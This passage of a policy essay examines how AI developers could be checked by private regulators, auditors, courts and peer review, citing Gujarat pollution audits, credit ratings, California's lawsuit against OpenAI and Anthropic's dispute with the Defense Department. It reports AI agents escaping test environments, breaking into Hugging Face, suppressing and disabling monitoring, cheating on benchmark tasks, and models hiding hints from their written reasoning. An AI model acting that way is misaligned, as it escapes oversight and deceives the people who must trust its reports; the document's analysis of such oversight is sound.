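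They also expect the market to work across borders. In their example, seven firms check facial recognition systems for fairness. Three inspect the training data, three test samples of the results, and one uses panels similar to juries. Each country licenses the firms whose methods it trusts, and a company picks a firm that its target countries accept, so the countries don't have to agree on a standard.

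The paper's example for frontier models is the risk that somebody uses one to make a biological weapon. The government would announce a date after which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. An expert group would license companies whose tests justify "high confidence" that the best available attacks can't get significant help from the model. The group would define "high confidence" and tighten the definition with experience.

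Regulators are harder to compare in this example than in the self-driving car one. Cars crash often enough for a government to compare one regulator's clients with another's. Biological attacks are too rare for that, so the expert group would have to judge the quality of the tests instead. This requires much of the technical knowledge that the government was assumed to lack.

### Verification organisations and the bills to create them

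Several American proposals use a related design, the independent verification organisation. Hadfield and Freedman describe it in an article that appeared with Fathom, the organisation Freedman runs. The verifier would be a licensed body that designs and runs its own tests of a developer's models. The government would define the acceptable risks and could withdraw the licence. Developers' reasons to take part would include lower insurance premiums, easier sales to governments and a stronger position in court.

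Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would let developers opt in to private certification and, in return, protect them from being sued when customers misuse their models. He wants government to authorise several certifiers so that their methods compete, and he wants certifiers to oversee the whole company rather than each model, since models change almost weekly. This arrangement could make developers take precautions that the threat of damages doesn't. But it replaces that threat with certification, so if the certifier is lax, victims of misuse are poorly protected and can't sue the developer either.

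California has gone furthest in creating verification organisations, but its bill, SB 813, now offers developers little of the legal protection it first tied to certification. Early versions presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if a private body had certified its model, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). A later version proposed a state commission on AI safety, which amendments on 24 August removed. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed the removal but still called the bill premature.

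On 9 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed what remained of SB 813. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until the start of 2028 to decide who qualifies as a verification organisation and on what grounds it can lose that status. Developers don't have to hire one. In a lawsuit, the fact that an audit took place is relevant but doesn't settle the case. Newsom also signed a companion law, AB 1405, which sets up a public register of AI auditors and standards for their independence, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports.

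Illinois took the opposite approach in July and made the audit compulsory. From January 2028, frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year must hire an independent auditor annually, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for the smallest company covered, the maximum first fine is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. A developer that considered only the fine would pay it rather than spend $50 million on a precaution. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit as a check on developers' compliance, which is narrower than a judgement that a model is safe. Auditors are also scarce. CPA Practice Advisor's column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) objects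 that the act relies on a profession that doesn't exist.

Ohio's HB 628 is closest to the original bargain. The Attorney General would license the verifiers, and courts would presume that the maker of a verified model isn't liable for injury or property damage unless the victim shows otherwise, according to an official analysis for the Ohio Legislature. The Ohio House's *House Bill 628* page shows the bill still in committee. Virginia has only told a legislative commission to recommend a licensing law, and a bill could follow in early 2027, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the campaign group Transparency Coalition.

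No state has yet built a regulatory market. Illinois requires customers to buy, and California is preparing to approve sellers, but neither state has set a safety outcome for judging the sellers' work.

### Would private regulators compete to be lenient?

A developer that can choose its regulator will prefer one that is cheap and rarely finds fault. A strict regulator would then lose clients to a lenient one, and competition would lower standards instead of costs.

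Hadfield and Clark accept that private regulators may help their clients cheat. Their main reply is that a regulator caught doing so would lose its licence and its whole business. They think regulators would be easier to police than companies, because the government might watch five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies. Regulators would also have a reason to report one another, since each gains clients if a lenient rival loses its licence.

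This last point would make the regulators rivals, with the government judging between them. However, a regulator would need evidence that a rival was too lenient, and the lenient regulator and its client would hold most of it. The paper also warns that two or three companies can't support a competitive market of regulators, and there are not many more frontier AI developers than that. A regulator that upset one of them could therefore lose a large part of its income.

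Hadfield and Clark concede that the design works only if the government is willing to pay for oversight and punish failures. They point to the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice after the American aviation regulator left much of the checking to Boeing and had too little money to supervise the company.

### The Gujarat pollution audits

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested whether auditors go easy on the companies that hire them. Gujarat required plants with high pollution potential to have a private auditor measure their emissions each year and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

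The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants in and around two cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 plants to follow new rules for two years and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made several changes at once: the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, and independent teams repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

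Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements put the true share at 59 per cent. Many false readings sat just below the legal limit, as if the auditors had picked a number that would pass. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report a false pass. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules reported more honestly under the new ones, which suggests that the false reports had more to do with how auditors got their work and pay than with who they were.

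Under the new rules, the plants' average emissions fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a modest change that came mostly from the dirtiest plants. The regulator was also most likely to punish those plants, so honest reports seem to have worked by making an existing threat of punishment believable. Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

The experiment is unusually good evidence because plants were randomly assigned to different rules. Its main limit is that the plants received all the changes together, so it can't show how much randomly assigning auditors would achieve without the repeat measurements or the central fund.

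### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the bank that assembled a mortgage security usually chose and paid the agencies that rated it. If one agency looked likely to give a poor grade, the bank could try another. *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011), written by a commission that Congress set up, found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had given its top grade in 2006.

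More competition does not seem to have improved credit ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found that as a third agency, Fitch, took business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting default. This is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment because Fitch's growth was not randomly assigned, but it bears directly on the claim that rival private regulators will keep one another honest.

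Hadfield and Clark blame the failure on a lack of oversight. The law shielded the agencies from liability for their mistakes, and no public body formally supervised them. Both explanations can be true, because the agencies had a reason to be lenient and faced no penalty for it.

### What this means for evaluators that AI companies choose or pay

The schemes differ in who picks the checker, who pays and who checks the result.

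| Scheme | Who picks the checker | Who pays | What keeps the checker honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | No routine repeat measurements |
| Gujarat, new rules | Random assignment | A central fund | Repeat measurements, then pay for accuracy |
| Credit ratings before 2008 | The issuer | The issuer | Reputation, with little public oversight |
| Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | Government audits and loss of licence |
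| California's SB 813 | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer may pay | Loss of official status |

California's law lets a verification organisation take money from the developer it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. That rule addresses the crudest conflict of interest, but California and Illinois both still let developers choose their auditors. Plants in Gujarat had the same choice, and one that disliked an honest auditor could hire another the next year. The evidence from Gujarat suggests that some auditors in both states will report what their clients want.

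The obvious remedy is to charge developers a levy, pay evaluators from the common fund and let a public body assign evaluators to developers. Even evaluators that want to be independent can end up relying on a developer's money. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paid for the $400,000 of AI usage in METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. An evaluator could use the fund to buy such access without asking the company under investigation.

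Repeat measurement is harder to copy for AI. In Gujarat, a second team could put an instrument in the same chimney and expect a similar number. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) points out that it is still very difficult to build AI tests that reliably measure what they are meant to. Two honest evaluators might therefore disagree about the same model, and paying for accuracy would then reward evaluators for agreeing with each other, whether or not they were right. A second evaluator could still catch the worst failures, such as tests that the first never ran. Because there are so few frontier developers, a public body could afford to have every important result repeated, whereas Gujarat could only repeat a sample.

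### What buyers and investors can do now

Until such schemes exist, AI developers answer mainly to the people who buy their models and shares. In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan (2026) gave buyers a way to compare models by launching its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how often AI agents cheat on their tasks in 25 test scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent.

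These figures address the problem Akerlof described. Buyers who couldn't tell an honest agent from a dishonest one can now compare the figures, and developers with low ones can advertise them. The gap between Google's two models also shows that a company's name is a poor guide to its models' honesty. Cheating is a favourable case for market discipline, though, because the buyer usually suffers from it. Customers have much less reason to pay for a model that won't attack strangers. The tracker is too new to show whether anyone has switched models because of it, and developers may learn to do well in its scenarios without making their models more honest elsewhere.

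Buyers could do more if the law gave them a duty to check. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a national register of frontier models, in which developers would confidentially tell the government how they trained and tested each model and what dangers they know of. Businesses would face penalties for buying an unregistered model, much as employers do for hiring somebody without permission to work. The government could then halt a dangerous model's sales by suspending its registration, even if buyers didn't understand the danger or care about it.

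Anthropic plans to sell shares to the public, but its investors have limited power over the company. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (Fortune, 2026) describes the structure in the company's filing of 26 October. A body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly own the company's stock. The seven founders' own holding company has a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else. The founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity and can do so without losing that vote. Their control ends only when the number of founders in the holding company has been below three for 90 days.

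Public shareholders who think Anthropic is taking too many risks, or being too careful, can therefore sell their shares but can't outvote the founders. That matters because investors don't reliably push for safety. They gain from fast growth, and limited liability means they can lose no more than they paid for their shares, however much harm the company does. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* that in November Anthropic delayed training its next model and asked for mandatory checks on AI. Shareholders with full voting power might have objected to the delay.

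Selling shares to the public makes a company disclose more. Anthropic's filing to sell shares, for example, revealed that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, had sent it an investigative demand. American law lets investors sue over false statements in such a filing, and short-sellers will be able to profit from finding those statements once the shares trade.

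## Courts: opposed parties, compelled evidence and binding rulings

A customer who doubts a developer's safety claims can refuse to buy but can't make the company hand over its test results, as a court can. Either side in a lawsuit can demand the other's documents and question its staff under oath, and a judge can punish a refusal. Each side also pays lawyers to find the weak points in the other's case.

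The law settles in advance who must prove what. In most American civil cases, the claimant must show that its account is more likely true than not, and it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. A judge can therefore reach a decision while much remains uncertain, whereas scientists may leave a question open for decades. The loser must obey the ruling or pay what the court awards. Judges usually publish their reasons for important rulings, so companies that had no part in a case can learn what the law expects of them.

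Some experimental evidence suggests that opposed lawyers search harder for facts. In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (1973), Lind, Thibaut and Walker had students play lawyers and buy facts about a case one at a time. When the early facts went against their side, students who represented one party bought more facts than students who worked for the judge. The extra searching made the case look more evenly balanced to the judge than the facts warranted. An AI developer with a poor safety record will likewise pay its lawyers to find whatever evidence favours it.

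Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that tort law, under which injured people sue for damages, largely governs frontier AI in the United States by default, because American developers face so few rules before release. Courts therefore already help govern AI companies.

### Who can sue, and who can afford to

Federal courts hear only claimants who have suffered, or are about to suffer, a definite injury of their own. This requirement, called standing, shuts out many people who worry about AI in general. Hunt, an AI safety advocate living in Hawaii, asked a federal court to stop OpenAI from offering its products there until it adopted safety measures. Hunt alleged harm to Hawaii's economy, culture and safety, according to Midpage's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), and OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case, partly for lack of jurisdiction. A state attorney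 general can bring such a case more easily, because the law lets that office sue on behalf of the public.

Courts also usually act only after harm has occurred. A judge can forbid something before it hurts anyone, but only if the claimant proves that serious harm is likely, and the developer holds most of the evidence. Even after harm, the claimant must show what was wrong with the product, normally by pointing to a design flaw and describing a safer alternative. According to an article in the National Law Review, this may not work for language models, because often nobody knows precisely why a model made a particular choice.

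A rich defendant can also make a case too expensive for the plaintiff to finish. In 1988 a lawyer for the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds wrote in a memo that the company had won smokers' lawsuits by making the other side spend all its money. Families suing AI companies face the same danger. The Next Web's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* counts more than 20 individual suits against OpenAI, some over suicides. States can afford to litigate longer than families can, and several have now sued OpenAI.

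### What California alleges against OpenAI

The largest test so far of a court's power over a frontier developer began on 16 November 2026, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the July attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from experimental models, tested them in a flawed environment, and ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. OpenAI has said that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

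Bonta also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public. The company had said that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight while, he alleges, it was breaking its own internal policies. According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

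The state makes these allegations "based on information and belief". OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). He added that OpenAI has since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

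The first of California's two legal claims uses the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove fraud under this law, the state must show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, but not that any particular person believed them or lost money. Proving this mostly means comparing the company's public assurances with its own records.

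The second claim, public nuisance, looks harder to prove. The state must show that OpenAI caused a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. Courts developed this law for things like blocked roads and foul smells. The damage at Hugging Face was fairly limited. The company said the intruders accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or applications. Much of the nuisance claim therefore depends on other incidents and the danger of future ones. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's agents also broke into foreign government databases holding health information and gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI.

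Pusateri's point about other labs may help OpenAI more with public opinion than with the judge. In a 1932 case over barges lost in a storm, an American appeals court held the tugs' owners responsible for not supplying working radios, although few tug companies supplied them. That case concerned carelessness, not nuisance, but in both kinds of case courts ask whether the defendant behaved reasonably, and a practice can be unreasonable even if the whole industry follows it.

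### What disclosure could reveal

Bonta had already served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, on 30 September. The state complains that it received public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Now that there is a lawsuit, the state can ask the judge to order fuller answers. If OpenAI disobeys that order, the judge can fine it or treat disputed facts as proved against it.

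The most useful documents would be the records of the 80 or more incidents. They could show whether the same weakness repeatedly let agents out, how soon staff noticed, and whether anyone proposed stopping the tests. Internal messages could show what managers knew, which matters because the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly endangered the public. The records might also help OpenAI, because 80 incidents would be much less alarming if staff had contained most of the escapes within minutes.

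Other states have tried to preserve the evidence. In August, 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to keep everything related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Alabama went further and issued its own subpoena, announced in its Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

The information OpenAI gives California won't automatically become public. Judges often let companies keep trade secrets confidential before trial, and many cases settle before then. But a trial can make evidence available to people who aren't parties to it. Elon Musk, who founded a competing AI company, took OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, to trial in 2026. During the trial, EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups, wrote to California's attorney general,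 Rob Bonta, asking him to revisit the deal that had let OpenAI restructure as a for-profit business. The letter cited evidence from the trial that the coalition had no power to demand itself.

### What the judge could order

The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it has sued. The total depends on what the judge counts as a violation. Counting each loss of control would cost the two defendants a combined $400,000 for 80 incidents, a small sum for OpenAI, but counting each misleading message to a customer would cost them $5 billion for a million messages. California courts have counted individual messages before, in a case over the marketing of pelvic mesh that cost Johnson & Johnson about $302 million.

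Bonta also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly, give up profits from the alleged violations and change how it works. The court's orders could matter more than the money. A judge might require properly isolated test environments, monitoring that stays on, and a report on every escape. Bonta's office recently obtained similar terms by agreement. In August, Meta settled claims by a coalition of attorneys general over social media's effects on children. The settlement includes $17 billion, default time limits for young users and an independent auditor to oversee compliance, according to an account that appears alongside the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

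The usual remedy for a nuisance is abatement, which means removing the danger. California's best-known recent example took 19 years. Santa Clara County sued paint manufacturers in 2000 over lead paint in homes, and in 2014 a judge ordered three companies to put $1.15 billion into a fund to remove the paint. An appeals court narrowed the order, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

Hyperdimensional's *For All Issues So Triable* argues that orders of this kind turn the judge into something like a regulator. It raises this objection to an earlier suit, in which the parents of a teenager named Raine asked a court to make OpenAI verify its users' ages, and it calls such demands public policy. The objection has some force, because a judge hears mainly from two parties and the order may affect millions of other people. It is weaker against California's suit than against a family's,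 because voters elect the attorney general and the state's legislature can change the law if it dislikes the result.

The case has barely begun. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Bonta was still explaining in his newsletter on 22 November why he had filed it. A defendant in California normally has 30 days from receiving a complaint to respond, and OpenAI can ask the judge to throw out either claim without a trial.

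### Character.AI and the empty purse

Families sued Character.AI over the deaths of children who had used its chatbots, which play companions and fictional characters. In the first case, brought by the mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida, the company argued that its chatbot's words were speech protected by the First Amendment. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to dismiss the suit on that ground. According to The Next Web, no other court has considered the question.

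In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology, agreed to settle that case and several others. The settlement spared the families a trial, but no court decided whether either company had been careless, so other developers learned little about what the law requires.

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In early December a buyer bid just over $32 million for the platform, and the sale needs court approval, according to Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

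Bankruptcy generally freezes lawsuits against a company. People still seeking damages become creditors, and lenders with a claim on particular assets are paid before them. If ten families each had a valid claim for $20 million, even the whole $32 million would give them only 16 cents for each dollar claimed. The buyer of a bankrupt business can usually take it free of old claims, so the product may continue while the people it injured go unpaid. This is an example of Shavell's judgment-proof problem, and it explains why claimants look for a richer defendant such as Google.

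The bankruptcy court gave outsiders another chance to object. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) reports one objection. The company says user data will go to the buyer, except the accounts and data of people under 18.

### Anthropic against the Defense Department

A court can also protect a developer from the state. Anthropic's contracts barred the Defense Department (now also called the Department of War) from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, and the company refused.

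President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might enable spying or sabotage, and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. Because the department relied on two statutes, Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

Anthropic won its case against the government in San Francisco on 27 August. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) illustrates what happens when a powerful party has to produce its evidence. The government's entire justification was a four-page memo, which an official had written after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. The memo relied mainly on the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude after installation. The government backed away from that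 claim when it became clear that the company had no such access, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

That left the department's distrust of Anthropic, based largely on the company's public criticism. Judge Rita Lin noted that days before the ban, Hegseth had proposed using a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. She ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its speech, given it no proper chance to respond beforehand, and acted arbitrarily. She also said the department was free to choose another supplier.

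On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on the second statute, by two to one. The majority found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the department's systems posed a risk that the statute covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In April the same judges had declined to suspend the ban while they considered the case. They weighed financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war.

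The two courts disagreed about what follows from nobody fully understanding these models. Lin thought it couldn't justify singling out Anthropic, since every developer's models are opaque. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that the two judges who later formed the Washington majority suggested at the hearing that unpredictability, combined with distrust of the supplier, might be reason enough. On their approach, officials may have more freedom to act against a developer because its technology is hard to understand.

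Each ruling has its critics. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts Lin's view that invoking "national security" can't end judicial review, but thinks she gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling widens the definition of a supply chain risk and leaves contractors unsure of their legal position.

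On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, and the matter was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In the meantime, the department can keep Claude out of its systems under the second statute, despite Lin's ruling on the first.

### How judges review agencies that know more than they do

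Judges regularly review decisions by agencies that understand drugs, aircraft or pollution far better than the judges do. American administrative law makes this manageable.

One way to constrain an agency is to limit what it may decide. Congress has to give it an "intelligible principle" to follow. On major questions, courts also expect Congress to have granted the power explicitly. In 2024, judges stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, so an agency can't easily widen its powers by interpretation.

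The other is to examine the agency's reasons, which lawyers call "hard look" review. A judge asks whether the agency considered the relevant evidence and explained how that evidence led to its decision. In 1983 the Supreme Court reviewed the repeal of a rule that required cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts. The road safety agency had repealed the rule because carmakers planned to fit belts that people could easily detach. The Court found this reasoning inadequate because the agency hadn't considered requiring airbags alone, an omission the justices could identify without engineering expertise.

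The reasons must also be the ones the agency relied on. Its lawyers can't defend a decision in court with a better argument they thought of later. A memo that officials write afterward, as in Anthropic's case, is suspect for the same reason.

### Applying those rules to decisions by AI

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, proposes similar rules for people who let AI systems make decisions about governing AI. He argues that an AI system resembles an agency in the two ways that matter: it may know more than its overseers, and it may pursue goals they didn't intend.

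| Rule for agencies | Counterpart for AI systems |
|---|---|
| Congress sets an intelligible principle | People give the system a clear and limited task |
| Congress speaks explicitly on major questions | People decide, or closely direct, matters such as critical risk thresholds and military autonomy |
| The agency considers the whole record and explains itself | The system follows a set procedure and gives reasons |
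| The agency gives its true reasons | Researchers check the reasons by monitoring the system's written reasoning and studying its internal workings |
| The agency invites and considers public comments | The system takes human input into account and addresses it |

In one of Caputo's examples, a developer with a limited budget for testing its models must decide which dangers to investigate. An AI system could divide the budget, explain its choices and get a human's approval for any very large shift. In another, an AI system researches and proposes the capability level at which a model should undergo full safety tests, and an accountable person accepts or rejects the proposal. Caputo calls the analysis preliminary and says that administrative law doesn't fit many problems in AI governance.

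The analogy is weakest on the rule about true reasons. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) point out in *The Digital Gorilla* that the law's standards for giving and reviewing reasons are still tied to human officials. When an official gives a false reason, there are usually emails, drafts and colleagues that can contradict it, and a witness who lies under oath risks prison. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked a plan to ask about citizenship in the national census because the official explanation appeared to be "contrived". The evidence showed that the Commerce Secretary had wanted the question before he looked for a department to request it.

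An AI system may leave no such trail, because its written explanation may not record what produced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer. When a hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. Later models may do better, but a court would need evidence of that before treating a model's explanation like an official's sworn statement.

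Caputo hopes that tools for inspecting models could eventually give people more assurance than they get from human agencies. Investigators can already test a model's stated reasons in a way they can't test an official's. Suppose a system refuses a developer permission to release a product and cites poor safety results. Investigators can improve only those results in a copy of the file and run the system again. If it still refuses, the results probably weren't the reason for the refusal.

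Such a test needs the exact version of the model, the original file and an accurate log of what happened. The AI system under review shouldn't be able to alter any of them. Boone reports that in October OpenAI found its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A court that relied on records those agents could access could therefore be using evidence they had edited.

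## Peer review: outside experts testing published claims

A judge can make a developer hand over its test results but can't rerun the tests to check them, as scientists with the right equipment can. Review before publication, replication afterwards and open criticism catch different faults, so it is clearer to separate them, although people often use "peer review" for everything scientists do to check one another.

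### Review, replication and open criticism

Before publishing a paper, a journal or conference sends it to a few experts, who typically spend some hours on it. They can notice a conclusion that doesn't follow from the evidence, a missing comparison, or a result somebody else published first. But they see mainly what the authors chose to write down, and nobody expects them to check all of it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, tells reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but not to verify every line.

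In a replication, another team repeats the study, which can expose a result that came from luck. Reviewers usually can't detect this. Suppose a team tests twenty useless drugs, using the common standard that lets one useless drug in twenty appear to work. On average, one will pass. If the team publishes only that trial, the paper may contain no error, but a second trial of the same drug will probably fail.

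Open criticism starts once a paper is public, when anybody can examine it without a deadline and compare it with other work. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks that developers use to measure their models. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken. But critics choose what to examine, so an obscure paper may never get this attention.

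Fraud often passes review because reviewers assume that the data are real. Somebody who invents data can also make them fit the theory neatly, so a reviewer finds less to object to than in an honest paper with messy results. Around 2001 the physicist Jan Hendrik Schön, of Bell Labs, published a series of remarkable findings about tiny transistors in *Science* and *Nature*. Other laboratories couldn't reproduce them, but that proved little, since they might have lacked his skill. Then physicists noticed that graphs from different experiments contained the same random noise. An investigation in 2002 examined 24 allegations and found misconduct in at least 16. Merton credited competitors with keeping scientists honest, but in this case they exposed the fraud only after the journals had published the papers.

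### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS has twice measured how far its reviewers agree. In 2014 the organisers randomly chose about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions and had two committees judge each one separately. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the results for the 166 papers that completed the process. The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021, after submissions had grown more than fivefold. They copied each chosen paper and randomly split its reviewers between the two copies, without telling the reviewers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) analyses 882 papers.

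| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected if both had chosen at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| One committee's acceptances that the other rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

In 2021, each committee accepted about 23 of every 100 papers, and only 11 of those were the same. Each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted, but they disagreed on only about a quarter of all papers because both rejected most of them.

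Either decision would have been reasonable for some of these papers. Disagreement in 2021 falls to 16 per cent if decisions the committees marked as borderline count as agreement. But the committees' choices became more arbitrary when they had to be more selective. One committee picked 29 papers for special presentation and the other picked 25, and they agreed on three.

Reviewers seem better at recognising bad papers than at choosing between good ones. Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence checked how often the 2014 papers had been cited. Among accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no significant relationship with citations. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. Citations are a rough measure of quality, since a paper can be cited often because it is wrong. The 2021 experiment also suggests that a second review helps to find serious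 faults. The conference turned down four papers that one committee had accepted, because of what the organisers considered a fatal flaw.

More agreement between committees wouldn't necessarily improve peer review. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by both accepting the papers with the most references, but they would both be wrong to do so.

A public body could measure agreement between AI safety evaluators in the same way, by having two teams run the same tests separately. The teams might agree more often than conference reviewers do, because whether a model will help with a cyberattack is a narrower question than whether a paper is important. Until somebody tries this, one evaluator's favourable verdict is weak evidence of what another would have found.

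### What happened when researchers repeated 100 studies

In the best-known large replication project, the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from three leading psychology journals and published the results in *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* (2015). Ninety-seven per cent of the original studies had reported a statistically significant result, meaning one that chance alone would seldom produce, but only 36 per cent of the replications did. The effects in the replications were, on average, about half as large as those in the original papers.

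Some of the 64 per cent of findings that failed to replicate may still be true, because a replication can miss a real effect through bad luck or by changing something important. In a 2016 reply, Gilbert, King and colleagues pointed out that replications succeeded about 60 per cent of the time when the original researchers had endorsed the plan beforehand, and about 15 per cent when they hadn't. They took this as a sign that many of the replications were poor copies. But researchers who privately doubted their own findings may also have been slower to endorse a new test. Either way, all 100 papers had passed peer review, which had given readers little idea which results would hold up.

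Replication should be easier with AI models than with people, because a developer can copy a model exactly and run it thousands of times, whereas a psychologist can't test the same students again in the same state of mind. The main obstacle is that the developer owns the model and decides who else may test it.

### What it takes to check a system card

A frontier developer usually publishes a system card with a new model. Like a scientific paper, the card describes the tests the company ran and their results, but no independent editor decides whether it is good enough to publish. The company also chooses what to leave out. Kirgis and colleagues noticed that OpenAI had advertised how its model GPT-5.6 Sol helped train a smaller model, saving researchers several weeks, but hadn't mentioned this in Sol's 81-page system card.

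The access a third-party evaluator needs depends on the claim it is testing. To check that a model refuses dangerous requests, the evaluator needs little more than a customer account and permission to attack the safeguards without being banned. To check that the model couldn't do much harm even if somebody removed the safeguards, the evaluator needs a version without them.

Outsiders need a company's records to check claims about its models' past conduct. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched for cases in which its own models had escaped from test environments. An automatic scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic reported four incidents and no others of similar severity. An outsider can't confirm this by questioning the model, and an independent check would be especially useful because Claude was reviewing the conduct of Claude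 models. Anthropic has agreed to an outside investigation by METR, with access to a wider set of transcripts and to staff who are free to share confidential information.

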